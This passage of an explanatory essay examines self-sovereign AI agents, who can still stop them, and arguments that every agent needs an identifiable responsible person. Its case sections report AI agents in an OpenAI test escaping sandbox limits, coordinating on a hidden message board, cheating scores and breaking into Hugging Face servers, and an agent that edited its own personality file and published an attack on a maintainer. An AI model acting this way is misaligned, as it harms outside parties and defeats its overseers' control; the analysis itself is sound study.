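However, hardly anyone measures profit. The paper mentions a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog articles and earned roughly $200 in a week, or about ten cents an article. That is revenue, so whether the agent made a profit depends on what the articles cost to produce. Some agent software uses a lot of paid model time, while the maker of one cheap model reports running costs of about a dollar an hour. At that price, the newsletter's $180 a month would cover six hours a day. Running day and night would cost about $720 a month, more than the newsletter earns even with 200 subscribers.

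Reliability over long jobs is another barrier, because an agent builds on its own earlier output and small errors spread. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, so modest improvements in a model can turn a losing business into a profitable one. The paper cites a team of Anthropic's agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, with little human guidance. But a compiler is easy to check by seeing whether it translates test programs correctly, while a newsletter has no such test for whether a story is true.

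Better models may help least with the self-improvement barrier. An agent that edits its own instructions or memory can lose skills it already had, and with no human watching, it has to detect the damage itself. Qu and colleagues don't expect scaling alone to solve this or the reliability problem, but Ball thinks the most advanced AI systems may already have all four characteristics.

Many agents so far, including those of Spore.fun, have issued tokens for people to speculate on instead of doing useful work. That can bring in a lot of money quickly, but it leaves the agent dependent on a single source of income and on the platforms where it promotes the token.

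### Who can still step in

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that an agent's power to resist its operator comes from the infrastructure it runs on and has little to do with how clever the agent is. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) divides that infrastructure into six layers: the model, its training, the computing power, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity (for example, an entry in a blockchain registry of agents) and its ownership. It also raises the concern that partial decentralisation in each layer adds up to a system nobody can govern. But an agent needs several of these layers at once, so a person who controls just one can often stop it.

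People usually control an agent at one of five points. Running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, inside an enclave removes some of these points of control.

| Who has a hold | What they can do | Does an open-weight model in an enclave remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of an upgrade key | Replace the program's code | Only if the code allows no upgrades |
| Company serving the model | Refuse requests or alter the answers | Yes |
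| Cloud host | Switch off the machine | No |
| Owner of the website in front of a contract | Close the site or turn users away | No |
| Issuer of digital dollars | Freeze the agent's tokens | No |

Upgrade keys exist because code has bugs. Developers of a smart contract often put a small contract in front that passes every call on to a second one, and whoever has the upgrade key can replace the second one with a new version. Nobody can change a contract that has no such key, which mattered in a US court ruling on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Agents in enclaves can have upgrade keys too, so anyone relying on an attestation should check who can approve the next version as well as what the current one does.

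The company serving an agent's model can do more than shut the agent off, because anyone who controls the model's answers can steer the agent without access to its key. TEE_HEE's key was in its enclave, but its model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, and the builders acknowledged that they were trusting that service to run the model faithfully.

Downloading an open-weight model ends this dependence, and Hu and colleagues expect such models to give agents more control over their own computing. Nvidia's chips can now run a model inside an enclave, which Allen and colleagues report slows a small model by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. Switching to an open-weight model also removes a safeguard. A company can refuse harmful requests and ban the account that makes them, but a few hours of further training can remove an open-weight model's built-in refusals.

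A cloud host can still stop a program running in an enclave by cutting the power, and TEE_HEE's builders said they could do this to the single machine it ran on. They had also programmed it to reveal its passwords to them after seven days. Running copies on other companies' machines makes a program harder to stop, because every host would have to shut down its copy.

Few people call a smart contract directly. Most click a button on a website, and the page makes the call. If the website closes, the contract keeps running and anyone with the skill can still call it, but it loses most of its customers. If the newsletter lost its sign-up form, it would get no new subscribers.

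Stablecoins carry a different risk, which is that the issuer can block an address from making transfers. A digital dollar is an entry in a contract that the issuer controls. The agent's private key still produces valid signatures after a block, but the contract rejects the payment. Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known digital dollars, freeze tokens when asked to enforce sanctions. If Circle froze the newsletter's $1,100, the newsletter could not spend any of its ten-month reserve. It could hold ether instead, which has no issuer to freeze it, but the value of the reserve would then rise and fall with ether's price.

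Moving everything into an enclave also creates a new dependence, on the chip's manufacturer, whose signature makes the attestation worth anything.

Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents become but can't prevent them from existing. That is probably right for an agent whose only aim is to survive, since it can move to whichever host checks its customers least. Surviving this way would be harder for the newsletter, because it also has to find 155 people willing to pay $2 a month.

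## What happened when people tried it?

The newsletter is imaginary, but since 2016 people have run several real systems that were meant to work without anyone in charge, or that the people in charge lost control of. In nearly every case somebody could have stepped in, but those people noticed the problem late or were unknown to the victims.

### The DAO

The DAO, launched in spring 2016, was an investment fund without managers. People bought tokens with ether, smart contracts held the money, and the token holders were to vote on which projects received it. According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, it raised more than $150 million, which made it one of the largest crowdfunding campaigns in history.

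No one had the power to freeze that money or correct the code. A member who disliked the majority's choices could leave with their share, but a bug made the contract pay out the money before recording the withdrawal. In June an attacker used the bug to collect the same share repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, the $50 million mentioned earlier. The contract had run exactly as written, and some people argued that this made the withdrawals legitimate.

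Fortune (2016) reported that no controlling authority could return the money, so a group of volunteer hackers called Robin Hood set out to "steal the money back". They partly succeeded. A waiting period in The DAO's rules also kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for about four weeks, which gave others time to debate a more drastic remedy.

The remedy was a hard fork, a change to the rules that every computer on the network applies. The new rules would include a one-off exception that moved the ether without its holder's signature. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, said in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) that neither it nor any other single body could make this decision. But its developers were already building the change into Geth, the program that most of the network's computers ran. Anyone could refuse the new version,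 though the people who write the standard software clearly have more influence over such a decision than an ordinary token holder.

The fork took place on 20 July 2016. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), it moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money, and roughly 85% of miners adopted it. The total is much larger than the amount stolen because it includes the ether that the volunteers had moved to safety. Some of the remaining miners kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the theft was not reversed.

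Most investors got their ether back, and no court has tried anyone for the attack. The rescue depended largely on The DAO's size, since it held about a seventh of all ether. Thousands of the people who ran the network had lost money or feared for the value of their coins. A lone victim, such as the shopkeeper ruined by the newsletter's false story, couldn't expect them to rewrite a blockchain for her.

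Some claims were too complicated for the recovery contract, so a small group of people took charge of a wallet set aside for them. They promised that any ether still unclaimed after 31 January 2017 would pay for work on smart contract security. DL News reports that the promise was almost forgotten until a researcher known as Fade came across the old blog post. By then, about 75,000 ether remained, worth more than $220 million, which is more than the original fund had raised in 2016. Vitalik Buterin and five others now lead a fund that will earn interest on the ether and spend the interest on security, with Ethereum users voting on some of the grants.

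### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey released on Twitter in June 2024, originally as performance art. It posted provocative and absurd messages, asked for money, and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fans then launched a token called GOAT in its honour. Hu and colleagues put the token's peak value at $1 billion in December 2024. They also cite an estimate that the tokens of all such agents were worth a combined $10 billion that month.

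Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its own Twitter account and wallet, but this is hard to verify because the chatbot, unlike TEE_HEE, came with no public proof that nobody else held its key. Whoever paid for its model and server could also have stopped it by not paying.

The chatbot worked as its creator, Ayrey, intended. It said odd things, and strangers bet on them by buying the GOAT token. GOAT later lost most of its value, and people who bought near the top had little basis for a complaint against Ayrey, who hadn't issued it. Even if no operator was steering the chatbot, anyone who held a lot of the token could still manipulate its price.

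Ayrey planned to place the chatbot's assets in a trust with human trustees, who would hold them and have a legal duty to manage them for a purpose or for somebody's benefit. The money would then have named guardians, which most agents with wallets lack. Whether someone harmed by a post could complain to the trustees would depend on the trust's terms, because trustees can manage money without having any say over what the chatbot publishes.

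### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went further and let agents multiply. Its developer, Marvin Tong, came from Phala Network, which rents out computing inside secure enclaves. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes it as a contest in which each agent has its own token, whose market value determines whether the agent breeds or dies. An agent whose token reaches a valuation of $500,000 can produce two offspring, and holders of the parent's token vote on the offspring's traits and purpose. If an agent's valuation falls too low, it "dies" and whatever is left in its wallet goes to its parent.

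The valuation in this rule is the token's latest price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist. Suppose there are a billion tokens and someone pays $5 for 10,000 of them. The price is then $0.0005, and the valuation is $500,000, even though only $5 has changed hands. Reaching a high valuation is harder in a real market, because the price has to hold up when people want to sell. But the rule still measures how excited traders are, and an agent can pass without having done anything useful for anyone.

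Chaffer and colleagues hoped that agents would "evolve" ideas faster than people can, but noted that this was the theory. They relied on publicly visible information, and two of the three belonged to a cryptocurrency DAO, so they were not hostile observers. By the end of 2024 the agents had reached a third generation.

Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong studied the same experiment in *Spore in the Wild* (2025), as a biologist would study animals in their habitat. Earlier simulations of artificial life ran in closed worlds and tended to produce a burst of novelty and then stagnate. Spore.fun's agents lived on social media and traded in a real market, and Hu and Rong treated it as an open question whether this contact with the outside world could keep evolution going. The contact also let in the attackers who planted a false memory in one agent.

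Humans could still intervene at several points. Token holders chose the traits of the next generation, and the builders could switch off agents that stayed unpopular for two weeks. But the rules gave nobody the job of dealing with harm. If an agent cheated somebody and then lost its followers, its remaining money would go to its parent, another program, and the victim would have to try to recover the money from that program.

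### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library that programmers use to draw charts. The agent had no token and no sealed keys, and it ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents released only weeks before. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, turned the contribution down. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

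The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. By the operator's account, quoted on The Shamblog, the operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack and the angry reaction to it, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

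GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, could also have intervened by suspending the account. The companies whose models the agent used could have cut it off, but the operator switched between several, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh could do little more than reject the agent's code.

Meanwhile, the agent's article was persuading some readers. Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to the agent's blog without reading his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the piece and admitted that an AI had fabricated them. Two AI systems had published false things about him within days, and he could trace only the second to an organisation that would correct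 the errors.

How far the agent acted alone is still uncertain. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without its operator's direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved and a person wrote the piece or prompted a chatbot for it. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have by hand, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, and outsiders only have logs of what the agent did on GitHub.

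Even the operator may not know everything that happened. The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters little to anyone but researchers, because this kind of harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. One of his readers objected that it matters a lot, since blaming the AI is a convenient excuse for a person who wanted to punish Shambaugh. That is a good objection about how much blame the operator deserves. It matters less for deciding who should answer for the article, because a person started the process under all three explanations.

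The agent's operator has never been publicly named. The operator gave what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology, and the agent went inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down. He found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt. He also asked GitHub to leave the agent's account up as a record.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

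The agents in the July 2026 incident were being tested by OpenAI and were far from self-owning machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could find weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because the company wanted to find out what they could do. They were supposed to have no internet access, and agents on separate tasks were supposed to work alone.

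The agents got around both restrictions. They left one another notes on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used code that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, as the base for their main attack. They then ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got credentials for the company's internal messaging.

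The agents seem to have been trying to raise their test scores. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks, or 22% of the total, had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer days earlier by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

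Some of the agents expressed doubts in their written reasoning, but no human was reading it or their messages at the time. One agent noted that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and it had early signs that something was wrong. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage the agents caused on 4 July didn't learn what these signs meant. They repaired the damaged system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, 68 days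 after the first note.

By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know the agent was OpenAI's until OpenAI said so publicly five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

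The agents were traced mainly because their owner, OpenAI, investigated an alert, made the connection on 20 July and owned up the next day. People often cite this case as one where the agents could be traced, but the agents carried no label that led back to OpenAI. Hugging Face or the police might eventually have identified the owner themselves, but that might have taken much longer than five days if the owner had less to lose by hiding or kept no logs.

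Once OpenAI had identified itself, people knew whom to hold to account. It published a technical report, restricted access to the main model involved, delayed some of its training and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent. He wanted the complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. He was not suing OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

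Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company's safety controls had broken state consumer protection law.

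On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group says it was harmed because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order against further intrusions, and its founder, Tyler Whitmer, also wants legal mechanisms that tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or a company. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

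### How rare is complete independence?

The DAO came closest to being unstoppable, and it was by far the simplest of these systems. OpenAI's agents, the most capable, were the easiest to shut down once someone decided to, which fits Hu and Rong's argument about infrastructure.

The DAO was also unusual among DAOs in having nobody who could repair it. Many later projects kept some form of human control. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022), in *Not so Immutable*, identified 8,225 distinct contracts on Ethereum whose code somebody could replace. A single private key controlled the upgrades in about half of them, and a wallet that needs signatures from several people controlled them in about 14%. These figures include upgradeable contracts that don't belong to DAOs, and they don't show how many contracts nobody can change. Still, an outsider who sees money in a smart contract shouldn't assume that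 nobody controls it.

Votes are concentrated too. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis looked at ten major DAOs in 2022 and reported that, in several of them, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. In a DAO with 10,000 holders, that would mean fewer than 100 people could outvote everyone else. Both measurements are four years old, and the balance may have shifted in either direction since. The fund that grew out of The DAO's leftovers is a more recent example of the same tendency, with six known people at its head.

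People can have this kind of control over a system without being accountable for it. A hundred large holders may be able to spend a DAO's treasury or dissolve the DAO, while an outsider it has harmed may see only their blockchain addresses. Similarly, in Shambaugh's case, one person had full control but there was no way to find them. Most of the systems described here that went wrong lacked a person who could be found in time or who was paying attention. All the systems that went wrong had some form of off switch, if a majority of a blockchain's miners counts as one.

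There are reasons to think this will change. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves to other machines or try to buy computing elsewhere, but they were trying to pass a test, and surviving a shutdown wouldn't have helped much with that. An agent with a longer-term goal might have more reason to try. Lotz also mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents behaving problematically. Many may be trivial, but if even a small share are serious, July's incident would look less like a freak event.

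So far, few agents have had both money and skill. Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents had wallets, but their money came from gifts and speculation. MJ Rathbun and OpenAI's agents could do skilled work for days at a time, but somebody else paid for the computing. None of these agents covered its own costs through useful work, and none kept running after everyone responsible for it had tried to stop it.

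Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, while others are convinced that mere computation can't be dangerous.

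## Why should every agent have a person who answers for it?

Scott Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent that attacked him, so he had nobody to complain to or sue. More than fifteen years earlier, a group in Britain had foreseen much the same problem with robots and written a rule to prevent it.

### From a British rule to a fourth law

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group wrote five rules, which went online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". Under the fifth, the person with legal responsibility for a robot should "be attributed". In the version for the general public, it should be possible to find out who is responsible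 for any robot.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the organisers mainly wanted to reassure people, because there was a fear that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics raised responsibility themselves. They had all seen how eagerly people treat machines as persons, and they thought companies and governments could exploit this by blaming robots.

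The group had two models to choose from. A British agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody at the time had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The group preferred the car model because people would want to stop a robot that was doing harm, and those it had hurt might want compensation. If a car smashes into your house, Bryson writes, you can find its owner from the number plate even if the car is empty, and the same should be true of a robot. (How to fit a number plate to software is a separate problem.)

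The rule is easier to accept because the registered person wouldn't always have to pay. Boden and colleagues wanted the designer and user to be able to share the fault when both had contributed to an accident, and they described a register as giving the injured person "a place to start".

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, built a theory on a similar idea in a lecture in October 2016. His summary on his blog, Balkinization, describes a "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program. He thinks the real laws of robotics should bind the people and organisations that use robots. Their central duty to the public is to avoid shifting the burdens of their activities onto others, and he compares breaches of it to pollution. A publisher that lets an agent send out unchecked stories can save money, much as a factory does by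 dumping waste in a river. One of those stories can ruin a shopkeeper's business even if the publisher meant no harm.

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A program has no such state of mind, so a publisher might escape the rule by replacing a reporter with an agent. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would have the law ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. They argue that, as a general rule, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

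Ayres and Balkin point out that the law is lenient about unintended falsehoods partly so that people aren't frightened into silence, and that a program can't be frightened. But its operator, such as someone who runs a small newsletter, might still drop a true story about a powerful person for fear that a mistake by the agent could be ruinous.

Frank Pasquale proposed his fourth law in 2017 in a published comment on Balkin's lecture. According to the comment's abstract, reprinted in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), he wanted to make Balkin's three laws viable. Duties on operators do little good if nobody can find the operators. The version in his 2020 book demands more than the British rule because systems must always indicate their creators, controllers and owners, who may be three different people.

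Pasquale also expects some machines to drift from their owners' intentions as they interact with people and other machines. So besides limits on how the code can change, he would require the original creator to build in a record of what influenced it. In Shambaugh's case, such a record could have shown who wrote the combative lines in the agent's personality file.

Under Pasquale's rule, anyone who hacks or disables a machine's limits becomes responsible for its wrongdoing. That seems fair to a company whose open-weight model somebody has retrained to remove its refusals. But if the hacker is anonymous, the victim again has nobody to sue. A creator might also build flimsy limits, knowing that the first person to break them will become liable. Creators should probably stay liable for limits that were too easy to remove.

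### The argument, step by step

Put together, these writers' reasons make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an agent does harm, somebody should compensate the victim, stop the harm and correct it, and others should have a reason to be more careful.
2. A program can't provide any of this.
3. An identified person can.
4. So every agent needs an identified person who answers for it.

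Few people would dispute the premise about harm, at least when the victim never agreed to the risk. The shopkeeper wants money for her lost trade and a correction sent to every subscriber. She would also like other newsletters to check their stories.

The premise about programs is too strong, and should be only that nobody can compel a program to put things right. A well-made agent could read her complaint, check the story again, send out a correction and pay her from its wallet. An agent that watches its budget might even respond to fines, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests creating an artificial "individual" that society could sanction. But if the program ignores her letters, she can't have it questioned in court or sent to prison, and nobody can take money from a wallet whose key is sealed in an enclave. The issuer of its digital dollars could freeze them, but that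 alone wouldn't pay her.

The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that all of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An agent with no identifiable developer or operator can act without one. She tests five legal doctrines on such agents, and each fails because there is nobody to bear the responsibility.

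CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) calls identification the fundamental governance challenge of the AI economy. But a victim needs more than a name. Werbach writes in *Agents, Inc* that, to function, the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, establish who authorised the agent and, where money or serious risk is involved, ensure that funds are available. An identified person may have no money to compensate the victim, or may be unable to stop an unchangeable smart contract they published.

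The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A fund that all operators pay into could compensate the shopkeeper without anyone finding out who ran the newsletter, much as some countries compensate people hit by untraced drivers. A hosting company could stop the agent. But a fund that charges everyone the same gives operators little reason to be careful, because a careless operator pays no more than a careful one.

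The word "every" is also hard to defend. The argument is strongest for agents that can seriously hurt people who never chose to deal with them. An agent that sorts holiday photos on its user's laptop can hardly injure a stranger. The British group left open whether a register should cover all robots or only those whose ownership isn't obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school or hospital. For the dissident with a banned archive, being named may be worse than any harm her software could do.

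### Power, not intelligence

Cleverness is the wrong test for picking out those agents. In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, the law professor Adam Kolber says that people's real fear about AI is the control they might hand over to it. He uses the term "artificial responsibility" for machines' ability to control important matters when humans have little chance to veto a decision or take back control. The term is confusing because this kind of responsibility means being in charge of something, whereas a responsible person has to answer for it.

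Bitcoin is Kolber's main example. The network moves billions of dollars with no person, bank or government in charge, even though it can't recognise a face or hold a conversation. He counts The DAO as another case, because its members put a great deal of money under the control of a set of simple contracts and had no easy way to get it back. By contrast, a brilliant chatbot that can only answer one person's questions has little artificial responsibility, unless it persuades that person to act for it.

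Kolber imagines a hotel run by a DAO in which smart contracts unlock the doors. If a bug locks the guests out, no manager can let them in. In his full article, *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018), Kolber also criticizes the slogan "code is the contract", which some people used to defend The DAO's attacker. He argues that the code doesn't contain everything the parties agreed to. He thinks sticking rigidly to the slogan makes systems more dangerous, because it gives people a principled reason not to step in when the code goes wrong.

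Naming a responsible person does little by itself to reduce this danger. The guests would know whom to sue, but they would still be standing in the corridor. Kolber's argument therefore supports a stricter rule for powerful systems, which is that someone must be able to take back control as well as answer for the damage.

In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025), Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, looks at the problem as a regulator would. He imagines an organisation of AI agents that starts trading shares one morning. By noon it owns large stakes in a dozen firms and is illegally using inside knowledge to trade ahead of others, but the authorities can't find its owners.

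According to Benedict, regulators usually assume three things: that they can identify the decision-makers, that they can hold them accountable and compel them to obey the law, and that enforcement takes place within a defined jurisdiction. All three held for OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Once the company came forward, Alabama's attorney general could send it a subpoena. None of them holds for Benedict's trading organisation, because its owners are anonymous, its layers of code may shield them from liability, and it runs on servers in many places.

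If every agent had a responsible person, regulators could again assume that there is someone they can identify. It would also help them compel that person to comply, provided the person had something to lose, such as savings or a licence. It would do much less to solve the problem of jurisdiction. If the person lives in a country that ignores foreign judgments, the regulator may know their address but be unable to enforce anything there. Benedict wants international agreements for this reason. He also wants trading records that anyone can audit and an off switch that regulators can use when an organisation threatens the wider market. He doesn't want regulators to count on a human always being involved.

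### When does being traced make someone careful?

Much of the case for traceability rests on deterrence, and simple arithmetic with invented figures shows how far it works. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $10,000 of harm to a stranger, and a $300 safeguard would prevent it. The expected harm is 5% of $10,000, or $500, so the safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole. Whether the operator buys it depends on what the operator expects to pay:

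expected payment = chance of harm × chance of being traced × amount the victim can collect

The victim can't collect more than the operator owns.

| Chance of being traced | What the operator owns | Expected payment | Buys the $300 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 or more | $500 | Yes |
| 40% | $10,000 or more | $200 | No |
| 100% | $4,000 | $200 | No |
| 80% | $7,000 | $280 | No |

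An operator who is sure to be traced saves $200 on average by buying the safeguard. If the chance of being traced is only 40%, the operator saves $100 on average by going without it. An operator who owns only $4,000 has the same incentive to go without it, even if everyone knows who that operator is.

In the last row, the two weaknesses combine. An operator with enough money to pay in full would buy the safeguard if the chance of being traced were above 60%, and an operator sure to be traced would buy it if they owned more than $6,000. The operator in the last row is above both thresholds but still doesn't buy it.

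Bigger penalties can make up for poor tracing, but only against people who can pay them. If courts catch 40% of the operators whose agents cause harm, charging those they catch $25,000 would restore the expected payment to $10,000 per incident. The larger penalty would make no difference to an operator who has only $4,000.

The problem gets worse with many agents. Suppose the operator with $4,000 runs 100 of these agents, each with an independent 5% risk of doing harm. The chance that at least one does harm is over 99%, and the expected harm is $50,000. Safeguards for all of them would cost $30,000, but the operator still can't lose more than $4,000. So a person who runs many cheap agents could be perfectly traceable and still have almost no financial reason to be careful.

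So a traceable operator also needs enough money or insurance to cover the harm. If the law made the operator insure each agent for $10,000, an insurer would have to charge about $500 for an agent without the safeguard, plus its own costs. The safeguard removes the risk and therefore most of the premium, so even an operator with only $4,000 would have a reason to spend the $300. This works only if the insurer can check for the safeguard. Otherwise it has to charge everyone the same, and buying the safeguard no longer saves the operator anything, though the victim would still get paid.

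The arithmetic also assumes that operators know the odds and care only about money. Some people would buy the safeguard because they don't want to hurt anyone, or because they would be ashamed if their name came out. Others wouldn't think about it at all. MJ Rathbun's operator, who barely supervised the agent, probably hadn't worked out an expected payment.

### Is it fair to blame someone who had no control?

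Making a person answer for an agent may be unjust, even if it is useful. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the idea that you can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.

Ordinary machines fit this idea well because they come with instructions, written or not. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to do that. The maker passes control to the user through the instructions, which describe what the machine will do.

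A machine that learns while it works has no complete instructions. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias says such mistakes aren't product flaws, because they are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error.

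More supervision won't always help either. A system that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to check. Matthias also observes that if an expert could watch every machine, nobody would need the machine. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", where nobody has enough control over what a machine does to be fairly held responsible for it.

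An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could, closely fits Matthias's description. But his argument depends on how much an operator has to foresee. The parents of the injured child couldn't have predicted the galloping, but they could have predicted that a robot running around a flat might knock somebody over. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, similarly argues that AI developers shouldn't escape responsibility just because a harm happened in a novel or obscure way. Matthias dismisses statistics, arguing that knowing how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors. He may be right about blame for a particular error, but the operator in the safeguard example knew only that there was a 5% chance of harm, and that was enough to make the $300 worth spending.

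Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, but the gap he describes is a good reason to be careful about punishment and a weaker objection to compensation. Imprisoning someone for something they couldn't have prevented is unjust. Making an operator pay for damage done by an agent that earns them money is closer to charging a factory for its pollution, and it doesn't require blaming the operator. Matthias himself mentions that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

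In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worries about the opposite outcome, in which people do find somebody to blame but it is the wrong person. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The wings then met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion,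 though the manufacturer had already known about icing problems and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes.

Elish finds the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in safety features were switched off while Uber's system was driving. But within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, but Elish argues that the job itself was unreasonable, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an emergency.

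Operators don't always become crumple zones, taking the blame when a machine fails. A radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish notes that the public heard about it only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that it can be risky to name somebody quickly, as a register of responsible people would allow.

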